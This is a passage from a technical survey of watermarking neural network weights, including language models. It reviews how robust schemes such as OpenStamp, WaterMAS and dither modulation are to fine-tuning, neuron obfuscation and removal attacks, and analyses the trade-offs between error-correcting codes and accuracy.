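Another approach is to put the watermark in quantities that change predictably. In *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use frequency components of an image classifier's filters, choosing components that fine-tuning should barely change.

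The idea is easiest to see with three weights in a row, w₀, w₁ and w₂. If the input is the same at every position, the filter's output depends only on the sum of the weights. Training then changes all three by the same amount, and the differences between them stay fixed. One frequency component of the filter is

F = w₀ + w₁ω + w₂ω², with ω = e^(2πi/3)

Adding a number c to every weight changes F by c(1 + ω + ω²), which is zero, so training that shifts the weights this way leaves F unchanged. Multiplying the filter by a positive number multiplies F by the same number. Shuffling the filters changes the order of their components but not their values.

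Real inputs vary across an image, so an ordinary layer lacks this protection. Tang and colleagues therefore add a branch of 256 filters alongside the network and feed it only the lowest frequencies of the signal, so the chosen components are nearly, though not exactly, constant.

To test a suspect copy, the owner matches its filters with those of the watermarked network and calculates the share of components whose cosine similarity is at least 0.995. This share was 100% in every reported test, including fine-tuning AlexNet and ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to two other image sets, scaling AlexNet's branch by factors of 10 and 100, and shuffling its filters in two random ways.

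The method needs the added branch, its restricted input and the original filters. It is also narrower in scope than the scheme of Luan and colleagues, because it shows only whether two networks share the same components. It does not decode an identifier or use an error-correcting code. The shuffling test rearranged only the filters in the branch. Shuffling the layer that feeds the branch would reorder the entries within each component, and the owner would have to restore their order before comparing the components.

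A separate branch is also easier to tamper with. When Tang and colleagues trained the network normally, disturbing the branch's weights left the network's accuracy unchanged in all eight tests, so the network apparently made little use of the branch. They then added a training term that makes the network fail if those weights change. With this term, the disturbance cut AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.3% to 43.6%. However, the protection also lowered accuracy before any tampering. ResNet-18 reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% for an unmarked network, and 50.3% on Caltech-256, compared with 54.6%.

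### Neurons that do nothing

Realignment is harder when the copy has more neurons than the original. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) studies dummy neurons, which an attacker can add to a network without changing its outputs. Some have no effect individually, and others cancel each other out. Because they change the size of the layers, a watermark extractor that reads a weight from a fixed position gets the wrong one. Adding dummy neurons reduced verification of nine published watermarks to chance, with no retraining and no loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues could remove the dummy neurons without the original watermarked network, but they needed it to recover the watermarks.

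In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more complete repair. Their program runs test inputs through the copy, looks for neurons with redundant responses, and removes or merges them consistently across all the layers they feed. They tested it on nine watermarks in four image classifiers, after adding dummy neurons equal to 20% of each layer, shuffling and scaling. About half of the bits matched before the repair. Afterwards, every watermark matched as well as it had originally, and accuracy did not change. The repair usually took less than a minute.

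These results also rely on the original network, which Jiang and colleagues used to confirm that the repaired weights matched the originals apart from order and scale. Their scores without this step are mostly still close to 50% for eight of the nine watermarks, probably because removing dummy neurons does not restore the order of the real ones. The ninth, RIGA, scored between 90% and 99% without the original network.

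All of these experiments used classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Jiang and colleagues do not carry their repairs through attention layers, so their method does not yet cover language models. Luan and colleagues did not test added neurons either. In principle, their matching could leave surplus columns unpaired, since assignment algorithms can also match sets of different sizes.

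## Whether erasing the watermark must damage accuracy

Owners would like a guarantee that nobody can remove a watermark and keep a working network. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) turned this wish into a formal requirement called unremovability: an attacker must fail to remove the watermark even when the attacker knows that it exists and which algorithm wrote it. For an identifier protected by an error-correcting code, the case for unremovability has four premises:

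1. To erase the identifier, an attacker has to make more than t codeword bits wrong.
2. Each wrong bit requires the weights to move by some minimum amount.
3. Without the secret key, the attacker cannot aim this movement at the watermark and has to move the weights much further.
4. Moving the weights that far damages the network's accuracy.

If all four premises are true, nobody without the key can erase the identifier and keep an accurate network. Only premise 4 involves accuracy, and the mathematical support is mostly for the other three, which are about distance.

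### The number of wrong bits

Premise 1 follows from the definition of the correction radius, as long as the watermark reader extracts the bits from the right weights. Reordering the neurons breaks that condition without reducing accuracy, and the owner has to restore the order before the premise applies again.

An attacker can also prevent the watermark from being decoded without erasing most of it. The 511-bit BCH code that corrects 55 errors can fail when 56 bits are wrong, even though the other 455 are still correct. The owner could then show that far more bits match than expected by chance, but could not recover a digital signature.

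### How much the key is worth

Suppose the owner spreads a codeword of this BCH code over 198,656 weights, as in the earlier example of a spread watermark. The shortest way to flip one bit is to move the weights directly against that bit's spreading sequence. The sequences are nearly perpendicular, so flipping 56 bits takes √56 times the distance for one bit. The whole watermark is √511 times as long as one bit's share. To erase the watermark, an attacker with the key therefore has to move the weights only √(56/511), or about a third, as far as the owner did to write it. If writing the watermark didn't reduce accuracy, there is little reason to expect that erasing it will.

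Without the key, undirected drift has to be about 16 times as long as the watermark to make 11% of the bits wrong, according to the drift formula. Having the key shortens the required distance by a factor of almost 50, so the argument depends mainly on whether an attacker without it can do better than undirected drift.

*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) proves that, for a simplified watermark reader, deciding whether a limited number of weight changes can flip every bit is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases quickly. The proof treats each weight as able to flip certain bits, so the problem is to find a small set of weights that covers them all. This is weak evidence that removal is hard, because an attacker doesn't need to keep the set small. In the cases that the proof constructs, raising every weight flips every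 bit at once. An attacker also doesn't need to flip every bit, since a coded identifier fails long before all its bits are wrong. The paper bases its practical security claims on experiments.

### The removal game

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of premises 2 and 3. Its watermark uses no error-correcting code and carries no identifier, so someone checking for it learns only whether it is present. A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a bias is a fixed amount added to a token's score in every context. The owner adds a secret random number to each of the n biases, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the key.

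They define unremovability through a game:

1. A referee generates a secret key.
2. The referee picks an original network and writes the watermark into it.
3. The attacker receives the watermarked network and returns a modified one.
4. The attacker wins if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the modified network's quality loss, measured against the original, is within a set limit.

The watermark is unremovable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

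To read the watermark from the weights, the owner uses the same calculation as in TATTOOED, with Δ as the spreading sequence. For an unmodified copy the resulting score is ‖Δ‖², or about ε²n. The detector reports a watermark if the score is at least τε²n, for some τ between 0 and 1. (It also requires the copy to be reasonably close to the watermarked network, which prevents false matches.)

An attacker who changes the biases by u changes the score by u·Δ, and has to make this product about as negative as −(1 − τ)ε²n. The theorem assumes that the attacker's knowledge of the original is normally distributed around the watermarked biases, with standard deviation ε in every direction. From the attacker's point of view, u·Δ is then a random number with mean zero and standard deviation ε‖u‖. Luck can supply a few standard deviations, but anything beyond about √(log n) of them has a negligible probability.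 The attacker therefore needs

‖u‖ of at least the order of εn/√(log n)

whereas writing the watermark took a change of about ε√n. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, removal takes a change roughly 70 times as large, apart from constant factors.

The same geometry applies approximately to a coded spread watermark, because the sum of several hundred random sign sequences looks much like normally distributed noise to someone without the key. The attacker's disadvantage is smaller, since hundreds of bits share the weights and each contributes only part of the signal. This is why the factor is 16 in the 511-bit example, even though that example has four times as many weights.

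However, the theorem does not support premise 4. Christ and colleagues define quality loss as the distance between the modified biases and the original ones. They prove that removing the watermark requires a large change to the biases, which is a loss of quality by that definition.

A second theorem covers detection from text. The detector adds up the secret numbers of the distinct tokens in a response, because the watermark makes tokens with positive numbers more frequent. The proof requires enough distinct tokens and varied enough text, and it assumes the attacker changes only the biases of the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who removed the watermark by other changes could use the result to work out a change to the biases alone, but they leave the proof to future work.

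### What the OPT experiments tested

Christ and colleagues watermarked two versions of OPT, a language model from Meta, and used them to generate stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. They detected the watermark in at least 80% of the responses from the version with 1.3 billion weights once ε reached 0.5. Another language model graded quality out of 100 and gave unwatermarked text an average of 59.9.

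They then attacked the 6.7-billion-weight version by adding more random noise to the biases. When the noise was as strong as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. When the noise was twice as strong as the watermark, the quality score reached zero at ε = 1, but the detector still recognised at least half of the responses. Noise five times as strong reduced quality almost to zero for ε of 0.6 or more. Detection failed in that case, largely because the model repeated itself so much that most responses had fewer than 20 distinct tokens.

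Quality therefore fell to 0 out of 100 before detection fell to 50%, which is consistent with the argument. But the argument is strongest for random noise, because the noise has no direction. By the calculation above, noise five times as strong as the watermark would change the weight-based score by only about 2%. An attacker who wanted to keep the model usable would try a different attack.

The text theorem also gives only a weak guarantee for responses this short. It limits the share of missed detections to exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. At ε = 0.3 and T = 100, the limit is 44%. Most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens, so their limit at the same ε is higher.

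### Attackers who can guess the original

The theorem depends on the attacker being uncertain about the original biases, but sometimes the attacker knows them. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that many open models have no biases in the output layer, so anyone can find the added ones and delete them. OPT, in its standard public code, is one of these models. Deleting the added biases restores the original model exactly, with no loss of quality.

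An owner can respond by hiding the watermark among weights that the network already has. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adds a secret matrix to the main weight matrix of the output layer. The secret matrix favours different tokens in different contexts, so it is harder to reconstruct from the model's text than the biases, which always favour the same tokens. As with TATTOOED, the developer has to keep the unmarked weights private, so the method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

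A watermark in a model's text makes some tokens slightly more frequent than they would otherwise be. Fine-tuning on ordinary text corrects these deviations, so it works against the watermark even if the original model is kept private and the person doing the fine-tuning doesn't know about the watermark.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, measured this effect for OpenStamp on two language models. They generated 64-token texts and compared each text's probability under the marked and unmarked models. They set the detection threshold for a false-match rate of at most 1% and saw no false matches in 500 unmarked texts per model. The perplexity ratio in the table is the changed model's perplexity on news text divided by the marked model's, so values below 1 are improvements.

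| Change to the marked model | Llama-2-7B: texts detected | Llama-2-7B: perplexity ratio | Mistral-7B: texts detected | Mistral-7B: perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 1.000 | 85.4% | 1.000 |
| 8-bit quantization | 94.8% | 1.006 | 86.0% | 1.001 |
| 30% pruning | 90.8% | 1.185 | 85.6% | 1.065 |
| Fine-tuning, 500 steps | 28.8% | 0.911 | 11.6% | 0.949 |

Pruning damaged the models but left the watermark nearly intact. Fine-tuning on about two million tokens of web text hid most of the watermark and made the models slightly better at predicting news. These results are the opposite of what the argument implies.

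Shekhar and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning and pruning affect the watermark differently. If the watermark adds d to a token's score and a later modification adds r, the average evidence per token changes by approximately the covariance of d and r. The evidence falls when the modification tends to lower the scores of tokens that the watermark raised. In Llama, fine-tuning reduced the evidence by 0.211 per token, close to the 0.216 that the covariance predicts. Pruning changed the token scores about three quarters as much as fine-tuning but reduced the evidence by at most a twentieth as much, because its changes were nearly unrelated to the watermark's.

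The same measurements show that targeting the watermark makes a change much more effective at weakening it. The size of a change is the largest rise in any token's score plus the largest fall. A change of size 0.44, aimed perfectly at the watermark, would halve the expected evidence of it in Llama. Quantization produced changes averaging 1.78 without reducing detection.

These results count against premise 3 only for watermarks that a verifier reads from text. Shekhar and colleagues kept the output layer fixed during fine-tuning, so the weights that carry the watermark did not change, and anyone who could read them would have found it intact. The signal in the text weakened but did not disappear. A random text from the fine-tuned Llama still scored higher than one from the unmarked model 97.5% of the time, and for Mistral the figure was 93.0%. A lower threshold would therefore recover many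 of the missed texts but produce more false matches. Shekhar and colleagues also tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on missed detections, but it came out at 100% in every case.

Fine-tuning was also the main threat in other tests of text-based watermarks. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) found that none of the existing methods they tested survived common modifications. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 60 million tokens, which weakened every watermark, including the bias watermark of Christ and colleagues. After the model was trained on instructions and answers, the detector still recognised the bias watermark in 96.5% of news texts but in only 70.7% of answers to instructions. The text theorem does not cover either case, because fine-tuning changes other layers too.

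*OpenMarkX* tries to counter this by training the model so that its watermark resists removal. It estimates the weight change that would erase the watermark and penalises the model if changing the weights in that direction weakens it. This could make removal harder, but it protects only against weight changes similar to the estimated one.

### Why a large change need not do damage

Premise 4 treats distance as a measure of damage, but a network's sensitivity depends heavily on direction. Near the end of training, moving the weights a distance aᵢ along each direction i raises the loss by approximately

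½ Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ²

where λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. If λᵢ is close to zero, the loss is nearly flat and the weights can move a long way before the network's answers change.

Most directions in weight space are almost flat. In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) studied a small image classifier with 410,880 weights and found that only about 900 directions had high curvature. They trace the flat directions mainly to near-symmetries. If a network had no nonlinear steps, you could multiply one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse without changing any output. The nonlinear steps break this symmetry only weakly, so the same directions stay almost flat. The classifier was simple, with 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they had rescaled its inputs to separate this effect from others.

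An attacker could avoid most of the damage to accuracy by removing the part of a random weight change that lies in the 900 steep directions. That part accounts for about 0.2% of the change's squared length, so removing it shortens the change by only 0.1%. A random watermark also lies almost entirely in the flat directions, so the remaining change would disturb the watermark nearly as much as before.

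The curvature describes only the immediate surroundings, so a direction that starts out flat may become steep further on. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, therefore move in small steps along flat directions. After each step, their method trains the network briefly to bring its outputs back to those of the starting network, and it recalculates the flat directions whenever the match gets worse. It needs a set of inputs but no correct answers, because the starting network supplies the outputs to match.

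In small recurrent networks that remember three bits, every network the walks reached still solved the task with more than 99.9% accuracy, although some stored the memories in a completely different way. In image models called vision transformers, the walks led to internal representations that differed more from the starting network's than those of independently trained models did. But some of the new recurrent networks coped less well with disturbances or lost their memories over long periods, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss part of the damage.

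Huang and colleagues did not test watermarks, and an undirected walk might have to be very long to erase one. In the 511-bit example, the necessary drift is about 0.18 per weight, probably more than the size of most weights in such a network. Moving to an unrelated network is a shorter route because it subtracts the watermark along with everything else. Two unrelated networks whose weights have the same typical size σ differ by only about 1.4σ per weight, and the second contains no trace of the first one's watermark. Undirected drift would have to be about twice that to give the language-model watermark of Brown and colleagues an error rate of even 3%.

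Weight decay also subtracts the watermark, so someone without the key could combine it with training that keeps the network's outputs the same. The watermark would then fade in the flat directions. This attack is plausible because Huang and colleagues' method works with any smooth objective, including smaller weights. How much computation it would take for a large model is unknown.

### Making the marked weights matter

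If an attacker can erase the watermark by moving the weights in flat directions, where accuracy barely changes, the owner can try to put the watermark in steep directions instead. *WaterMAS* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2024) does this by training the rest of the network to depend on the exact values of the marked weights.

The owner secretly selects weights from all over the network, sets them to values taken from the pixels of a small image, and freezes them. At each training step, the program calculates g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the marked weights w, and finds the nearby point

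w′ = w − ρg/‖g‖, with ρ = 0.01

The point w′ is approximately where the loss is lowest at a given distance from w, the values of the marked weights. The program then adjusts the other weights to lower the loss at w and raise it at w′. If even the most favourable small change to the marked weights makes the network worse, other small changes should too.

The table shows three of the five networks tested, each with 3,072 marked weights. The last column gives the accuracy lost when an attacker who has the key overwrites those weights.

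| Network (CIFAR-10) | Error without watermark | Error with watermark | Error after 25 more epochs | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 9.56% | 10.64% | 9.58% | 1.4 points |
| MobileNetV3 | 27.11% | 26.34% | 25.43% | 10.2 points |
| SwinT | 16.28% | 21.15% | 20.60% | 36.6 points |

Fine-tuning for 25 epochs improved all three networks and left the WaterMAS watermark readable. With 12,288 marked weights, removing the watermark lowered accuracy by 50 points for MobileNetV3 and 51 for SwinT. In the same tests, removing Uchida's watermark with the key barely reduced accuracy. WaterMAS is a rare attempt to make erasure damage accuracy even when the attacker knows where the watermark is.

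Both the protection and the accuracy lost by adding the watermark vary a lot between networks. VGG16 lost little accuracy when the watermark was removed, while SwinT was 4.9 points less accurate with the watermark than without it. An older scheme by Tartaglione and colleagues samples random changes to the marked weights and trains the network to fail under them. At this size, removing its watermark damaged the accuracy of VGG16 and MobileNetV3 more than removing the WaterMAS watermark did. The older scheme also took over eight minutes per epoch for MobileNetV3, compared with 57 seconds for WaterMAS.

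The noise test is hard to reconcile with the claim that small changes do harm. De Sousa Trias and colleagues report adding noise with five times the standard deviation of the weights, yet VGG16's error rose only from 10.64% to 10.92%. Noise that strong should ruin almost any network, particularly one trained to be sensitive. The actual noise was probably much weaker than reported.

A more serious gap is that they report no retraining after removal. An attacker who overwrites a few thousand weights can train the millions of others to compensate, much as people retrain a network after pruning. The table shows the losses from removal before any such retraining.

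WaterMAS also stores only one bit of information, the presence or absence of the image, without an error-correcting code. An owner could write a codeword into the sensitive weights instead. But an attacker with the key would then only have to change enough weights to corrupt more bits than the code can correct, which should damage accuracy less than overwriting all the sensitive weights.

### Attackers who can retrain

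Someone with enough data and computing power can train a new network and discard the stolen one, and no watermark can prevent that. Christ and colleagues rule out this attacker by assuming that the attacker has limited knowledge of what good text looks like. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) gives the attacker the original training data but limits the attacker's computing power, on the grounds that anyone who could train the network from scratch would have no reason to steal it.

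This reply works only if removing the watermark takes about as many resources as training. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack on query-only watermarks that takes as long as training a network but needs no correct labels, which are often the expensive part of a dataset. The fine-tuning that hid OpenStamp's signal from the text detector used only two million tokens, about a millionth of the two trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2.

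Replacing the marked part of a network can take a lot of training. Bakshi and colleagues reset Llama's output layer to random values and retrained it with everything else frozen. After 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15.1 for the watermarked model. This probably overstates the difficulty, because fitting a last layer on top of frozen ones is a convex problem. Training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, so better settings should come much closer to the original. An attacker could also start from the marked layer, which already works.

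The best-known general result concerns watermarks in generated text and images, not in weights. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can remove any such watermark if two conditions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether an output is as good as the one before, and must have a way to make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and can eventually lead to any good output. The attacker makes these changes one at a time and keeps only those that do not lower the quality. After enough steps, the output is practically independent of where it started, and so of the secret key. The detector then flags it no more often than it flags unwatermarked outputs.

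The attack was tested on three watermarks in text from Llama 2. For one of them, the signal fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6. GPT-4 compared the attacked texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, and rated them only 0.07 to 0.09 lower on average.

An analogous attack on weights would change the network slightly, test its accuracy, keep the change if accuracy held up, and repeat. Testing accuracy is easy, and the walks of Huang and colleagues suggest that good networks form large connected regions. But we lack a limit on the number of steps the attack would need. Replacing a few words many times can turn an essay into a different essay, but changing billions of weights until they no longer depend on their starting values might take as much computation as training. The theorem therefore makes unremovable weight watermarks doubtful, but removal might still take too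 much computation to be worthwhile.

In theory, it can be simple to remove a query-only watermark without changing any answer in normal use. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers secret inputs outside the normal range and asks whether some network of limited size gives the same answers as the original on all normal inputs but a different answer to at least one secret input. If linear constraints define the normal range, as he assumes, an attacker can add a chain of neurons for each constraint that outputs zero when an input satisfies it and a positive number otherwise. Connecting these chains to the output changes the answers only outside the normal range. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret inputs, and only the limit on the network's size can prevent the attack.

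Real images and texts have no such clear boundary, and an identifier protected by an error-correcting code would still be recoverable after up to t changed answers. Wurm's practical conclusion still applies to all the experiments described here. A failed attack shows that one modified network kept its watermark, but it doesn't establish unremovability, which is a claim about every network an attacker could produce.

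### When the argument holds

The argument is sound for a limited kind of attacker and watermark:

- The owner can read the weights and match them to the original ones, so that reordering or scaling does not hide the identifier.
- The attacker has neither the key nor the unmarked weights, and cannot guess either from the network's design or from other recipients' copies.
- The attacker's changes are unrelated to the watermark. Training must not gradually shrink it or correct the deviations it causes.
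- The drift needed to exceed the code's threshold is large compared with the weights themselves, and the attacker does not steer it into flat directions.
- Training a replacement, or retraining the copy until it forgets the watermark, costs more than the attacker is willing to spend.

Rounding and moderate pruning usually meet these conditions, and so does light fine-tuning when the owner reads the weights directly. A determined attacker can violate the third and fourth conditions without knowing the key. Against such an attacker, an owner can reasonably claim that erasing the identifier takes data, computation and some skill, but not that doing so must make the network less accurate.

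## The trade-off between robustness, identifier length and accuracy

Making a watermark survive more drift usually reduces either the network's accuracy or the number of bits the identifier can hold. The owner chooses the embedding strength, the number of weights, the identifier length and the code rate. Xu and colleagues consider some trade-off between performance and identifier length inevitable, and write that methods for fine control over it remain largely unexplored. For a spread watermark, the formulas for drift and curvature already give a good estimate of the trade-off.

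### What each choice changes

A watermark whose n codeword bits share R weights has the length L = γ√(Rn), so the signal of each bit, γR, equals L√(R/n). Undirected drift of a typical size u per weight adds noise of u√R. The number of weights cancels out:

p ≈ Q(L/(u√n))

This leaves out the interference between bits, which is small once the drift is several times as large as the watermark. If the code can handle a raw error rate of up to p, each weight can drift by

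u = L/(z√n), with z = Q⁻¹(p)

Adding a watermark in random directions to a trained network raises its loss by about ½λL² on average, where λ is the average curvature of the loss over the marked weights.

| Change | Tolerable drift per weight | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Double the strength | 2 times | 4 times |
| Double the identifier length, same total change L | 0.7 times | same |
| Double the number of weights, same change to each | 1.4 times | 2 times |
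| Double the number of weights, same total change L | same | same |

The last two rows show that the earlier result, in which spreading a bit over four times as many weights doubles the tolerable drift, holds only because the total change doubles too. With L fixed, extra weights make each change smaller and harder to notice, and losing any one weight matters less. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) gives a reason to pick the weights' positions at random, which is that weights carrying the same bit are then more likely to change independently.

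The table assumes all the weights are equally sensitive. An owner who can find less sensitive weights lowers λ and loses less accuracy for the same L. Embedding during training can also reduce accuracy by less than the formula predicts, as Uchida and colleagues found.

### What a code gains at equal weight change

In the earlier comparison, at a raw error rate of 3%, an uncoded 128-bit identifier survived 2.0% of the time and two BCH(127,64) blocks survived 99.7% of the time. This overstates the benefit of coding because the two blocks have 254 bits, so for the same L each bit gets only √(128/254), or 71%, of the signal an uncoded bit would get. Drift that flips 3% of the coded bits would flip only 0.4% of the uncoded ones, and the uncoded identifier would survive about 60% of the time.

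Le Goff (2023), in *Error-Correcting Codes*, makes the same point about radio: a fair comparison gives each bit of the message the same energy with and without the code, which puts the coded bits at a disadvantage. For a watermark, the equivalent is to fix L and ask how much drift the identifier can survive. Suppose that the owner accepts a 1% chance of failure:

1. Without a code, all 128 bits must survive, so the error rate can be at most 0.0079%, which requires z = 3.78.
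2. With two blocks, each may fail 0.5% of the time. By the failure formula, the raw error rate can then be up to 3.5%, which requires only z = 1.81.
3. The ratio of the tolerable drifts is (3.78 × √128)/(1.81 × √254) = 1.48.

The code therefore lets the weights drift about 1.5 times as far. The owner could instead keep the same robustness and shorten the watermark by a third, which would cut the rise in loss by more than half.

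This calculation assumes that the drift is unrelated to the key, that the owner subtracts the original weights before reading, and that the decoder uses only the signs of the readings. The same method works for other codes:

| Encoding of the identifier | Codeword bits | Signal per bit | Highest raw error rate | Tolerable drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 1.00 | 0.008% | 1.00 |
| Three copies of each bit, majority vote | 384 | 0.58 | 0.5% | 0.85 |
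| Two BCH(127,64) blocks | 254 | 0.71 | 3.5% | 1.48 |
| BCH(255,131) | 255 | 0.71 | 4.1% | 1.54 |
| BCH(511,130) | 511 | 0.50 | 8.0% | 1.34 |

BCH(511,130) can correct about twice the raw error rate of the shorter codes, but it tolerates less drift because the signal of every bit is halved, and the additional corrections don't make up for that loss. An owner who compares codes only by the error rate they can correct would therefore pick the wrong one.

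Repetition with a majority vote is worse than no code. CircuitBread's *Block Channel Coding* reaches the same conclusion for a transmitter with fixed power. The vote is a form of hard decoding, so two weak wrong readings outvote a strong correct one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to binary block codes* discusses this loss for hard decoding in general.

The best decoder for a repetition code adds up the three readings instead, and then repetition neither helps nor hurts. If a bit is spread over 1,500 weights, they can be divided into three groups of 500 that each hold a copy of the bit. The sum of the three partial readings is exactly the reading over all 1,500 weights, so the repetition code is equivalent to a longer spreading sequence. The usual estimate of coding gain, which a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives as kd/n, leads to the same conclusion, because a repetition code has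 k = 1 and d = n, so its gain is 1. A BCH code does better because each check bit depends on many identifier bits, which moves the codewords further apart than separate copies would.

Shannon's theory implies that, at any code rate, the squared signal for each identifier bit summed over the codeword must be at least 2 ln 2, or 1.39, times the noise variance. The uncoded identifier uses 3.78², or 14.3, times the noise variance per bit. Even a perfect code with soft decoding could therefore multiply the tolerable drift by at most √(14.3/1.39), or 3.2.

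### Longer identifiers in an image generator

Wang (2026), in *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes*, measured the effect of splitting a signal among more bits. A flow-matching model turns random noise into an image by moving it step by step along a learned velocity. Wang trained such a model to add a small secret signal to its velocities. The signal's total strength was fixed, so each of n bits had an amplitude proportional to 1/√n, and there was no redundancy.

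| Identifier length | Bits correct | Whole identifier recovered | Image quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 99.90% | 93.5% | 1.052 |
| 96 bits | 98.18% | 16.0% | 1.045 |
| 128 bits | 97.07% | 1.0% | 1.044 |

The quality score is the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, divided by the same distance for the unmarked model, so a score of 1 means no loss of quality. The score hardly changed with the length of the identifier, as expected when the total strength is fixed, but longer identifiers were less reliable.

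In the last row, 2.9% of the bits were wrong. If the errors were independent, a BCH(127,64) codeword in those positions would be recovered more than 99.8% of the time. It would carry 64 identifier bits. Without a code, Wang recovered 64 bits only 93.5% of the time. The error rate varied between models, but even at 4.2%, one standard deviation above the average, the codeword would fail less than 2% of the time.

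### Writing bits with smaller changes

An owner can also reduce how much the weights have to change. Under Uchida's sign rule, a projection that starts far below zero has to move a long way to store a 1. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, by Yue Li, Benedetta Tondi and Mauro Barni, divides the number line into many narrow bands that alternate between 0 and 1, so a projection is always close to a band for the bit it has to store.

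The bands come from two interleaved sets of points with spacing Δ:

- for a 0: …, −Δ, 0, Δ, 2Δ, …
- for a 1: …, −Δ/2, Δ/2, 3Δ/2, …

The owner writes a bit by moving the projection to the nearest point in the set that matches the bit, and reads it by checking which set contains the point nearest the projection.

For example, take the weights −0.050, 0.030, 0.020 and −0.014, the sequence ½(+, −, +, +) and Δ = 0.02. The projection is

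½(−0.050 − 0.030 + 0.020 − 0.014) = −0.037

The nearest points for a 1 are −0.03 and −0.05. The owner moves the projection up by 0.007 to −0.03, which changes each weight by 0.0035, to −0.0465, 0.0265, 0.0235 and −0.0105. The owner now reads the bit correctly unless drift moves the projection by more than Δ/4, or 0.005. Under the sign rule, the same margin would require moving the projection to +0.005, six times as far.

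Over many bits, the typical move is Δ/√12, or 1.15 times the margin. An owner who subtracts the original weights before reading, as in TATTOOED, needs a move of exactly the margin. Dither modulation therefore requires only slightly larger moves, and the owner doesn't need to store the original weights. However, drift in either direction can cause an error, whereas under the sign rule half of all drift makes a bit harder to flip.

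Li, Tondi and Barni embed the bits during training. They kept Uchida's loss but replaced its single step from 0 to 1 with a wave, so that a bit reads as 1 when sin(βs) is positive, where s is a projection. A larger β narrows the bands of s that correspond to each bit value. They tested the method on an image classifier with an error rate of 8.73% on the CIFAR-10 test set without a watermark.

| Averaged weights | Identifier bits | Sign rule: test error | Sign rule: bits wrong | Dither modulation: test error | Dither modulation: bits wrong |
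|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 256 | 8.15% | 0 | 8.20% | 0 |
| 576 | 1,024 | 8.90% | 0 | 7.63% | 0 |
| 576 | 1,200 | 8.05% | 15.7% | 7.96% | 0 |
| 1,152 | 2,048 | 8.93% | 0 | 7.85% | 0 |
| 1,152 | 2,400 | 8.22% | 12.5% | 8.22% | 0 |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 8.60% | 0 | 7.64% | 0 |
| 2,304 | 4,800 | 8.25% | 11.9% | 8.65% | 0 |
| 4,032 (three layers) | 7,168 | 9.97% | 0 | 8.31% | 0 |
| 4,032 (three layers) | 8,400 | 9.75% | 13.1% | 8.19% | 0 |

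In each layer, the sign rule fails above two bits per averaged weight, the limit predicted by Cover's theorem. The theorem covers rules with a single threshold, so the limit does not apply to dither modulation, which has many. In two other networks, the sign rule already failed at about 1,000 bits in 576 weights, which is below the limit, so training does not always find a solution that exists.

The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in capacity. Most of the watermarked networks were more accurate than the unmarked one, which Li, Tondi and Barni attribute to the extra loss term reducing overfitting. But they picked β = 10 from seven values because it gave the lowest test error and no wrong bits for the 1,024-bit identifier. The other six values gave test errors between 8.10% and 10%, so the 7.63% in the table is partly due to selection.

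Narrow bands leave a small margin for drift. At β = 10 each band is 0.31 wide, so a shift of 0.16 or less can flip a bit. Both methods kept all their bits through 120 epochs of further training on CIFAR-10. When Li, Tondi and Barni instead fine-tuned networks with 256-bit identifiers to recognise traffic signs, 51% of the bits were wrong with dither modulation and 42% with the sign rule. No practical code could recover the identifier at either rate. The sign rule's readings were still better than chance, but dither modulation's were not, because its readings become random once drift carries the projections across several bands.

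### Measurements on large language models

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) measures most directly how watermark strength affects accuracy in language models. It adds normally distributed noise to one weight matrix and later tests whether a text came from the marked model. The noise carries no identifier, but a coded spread watermark of equal strength in the same matrix should affect accuracy about as much.

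| Model | Variance of the noise | Maths problems solved, unmarked | Maths problems solved, marked | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.0003 | 63.0% | 61.1% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00001 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 1.9% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | 0.001 | 84.2% | 85.5% | 2.2% |

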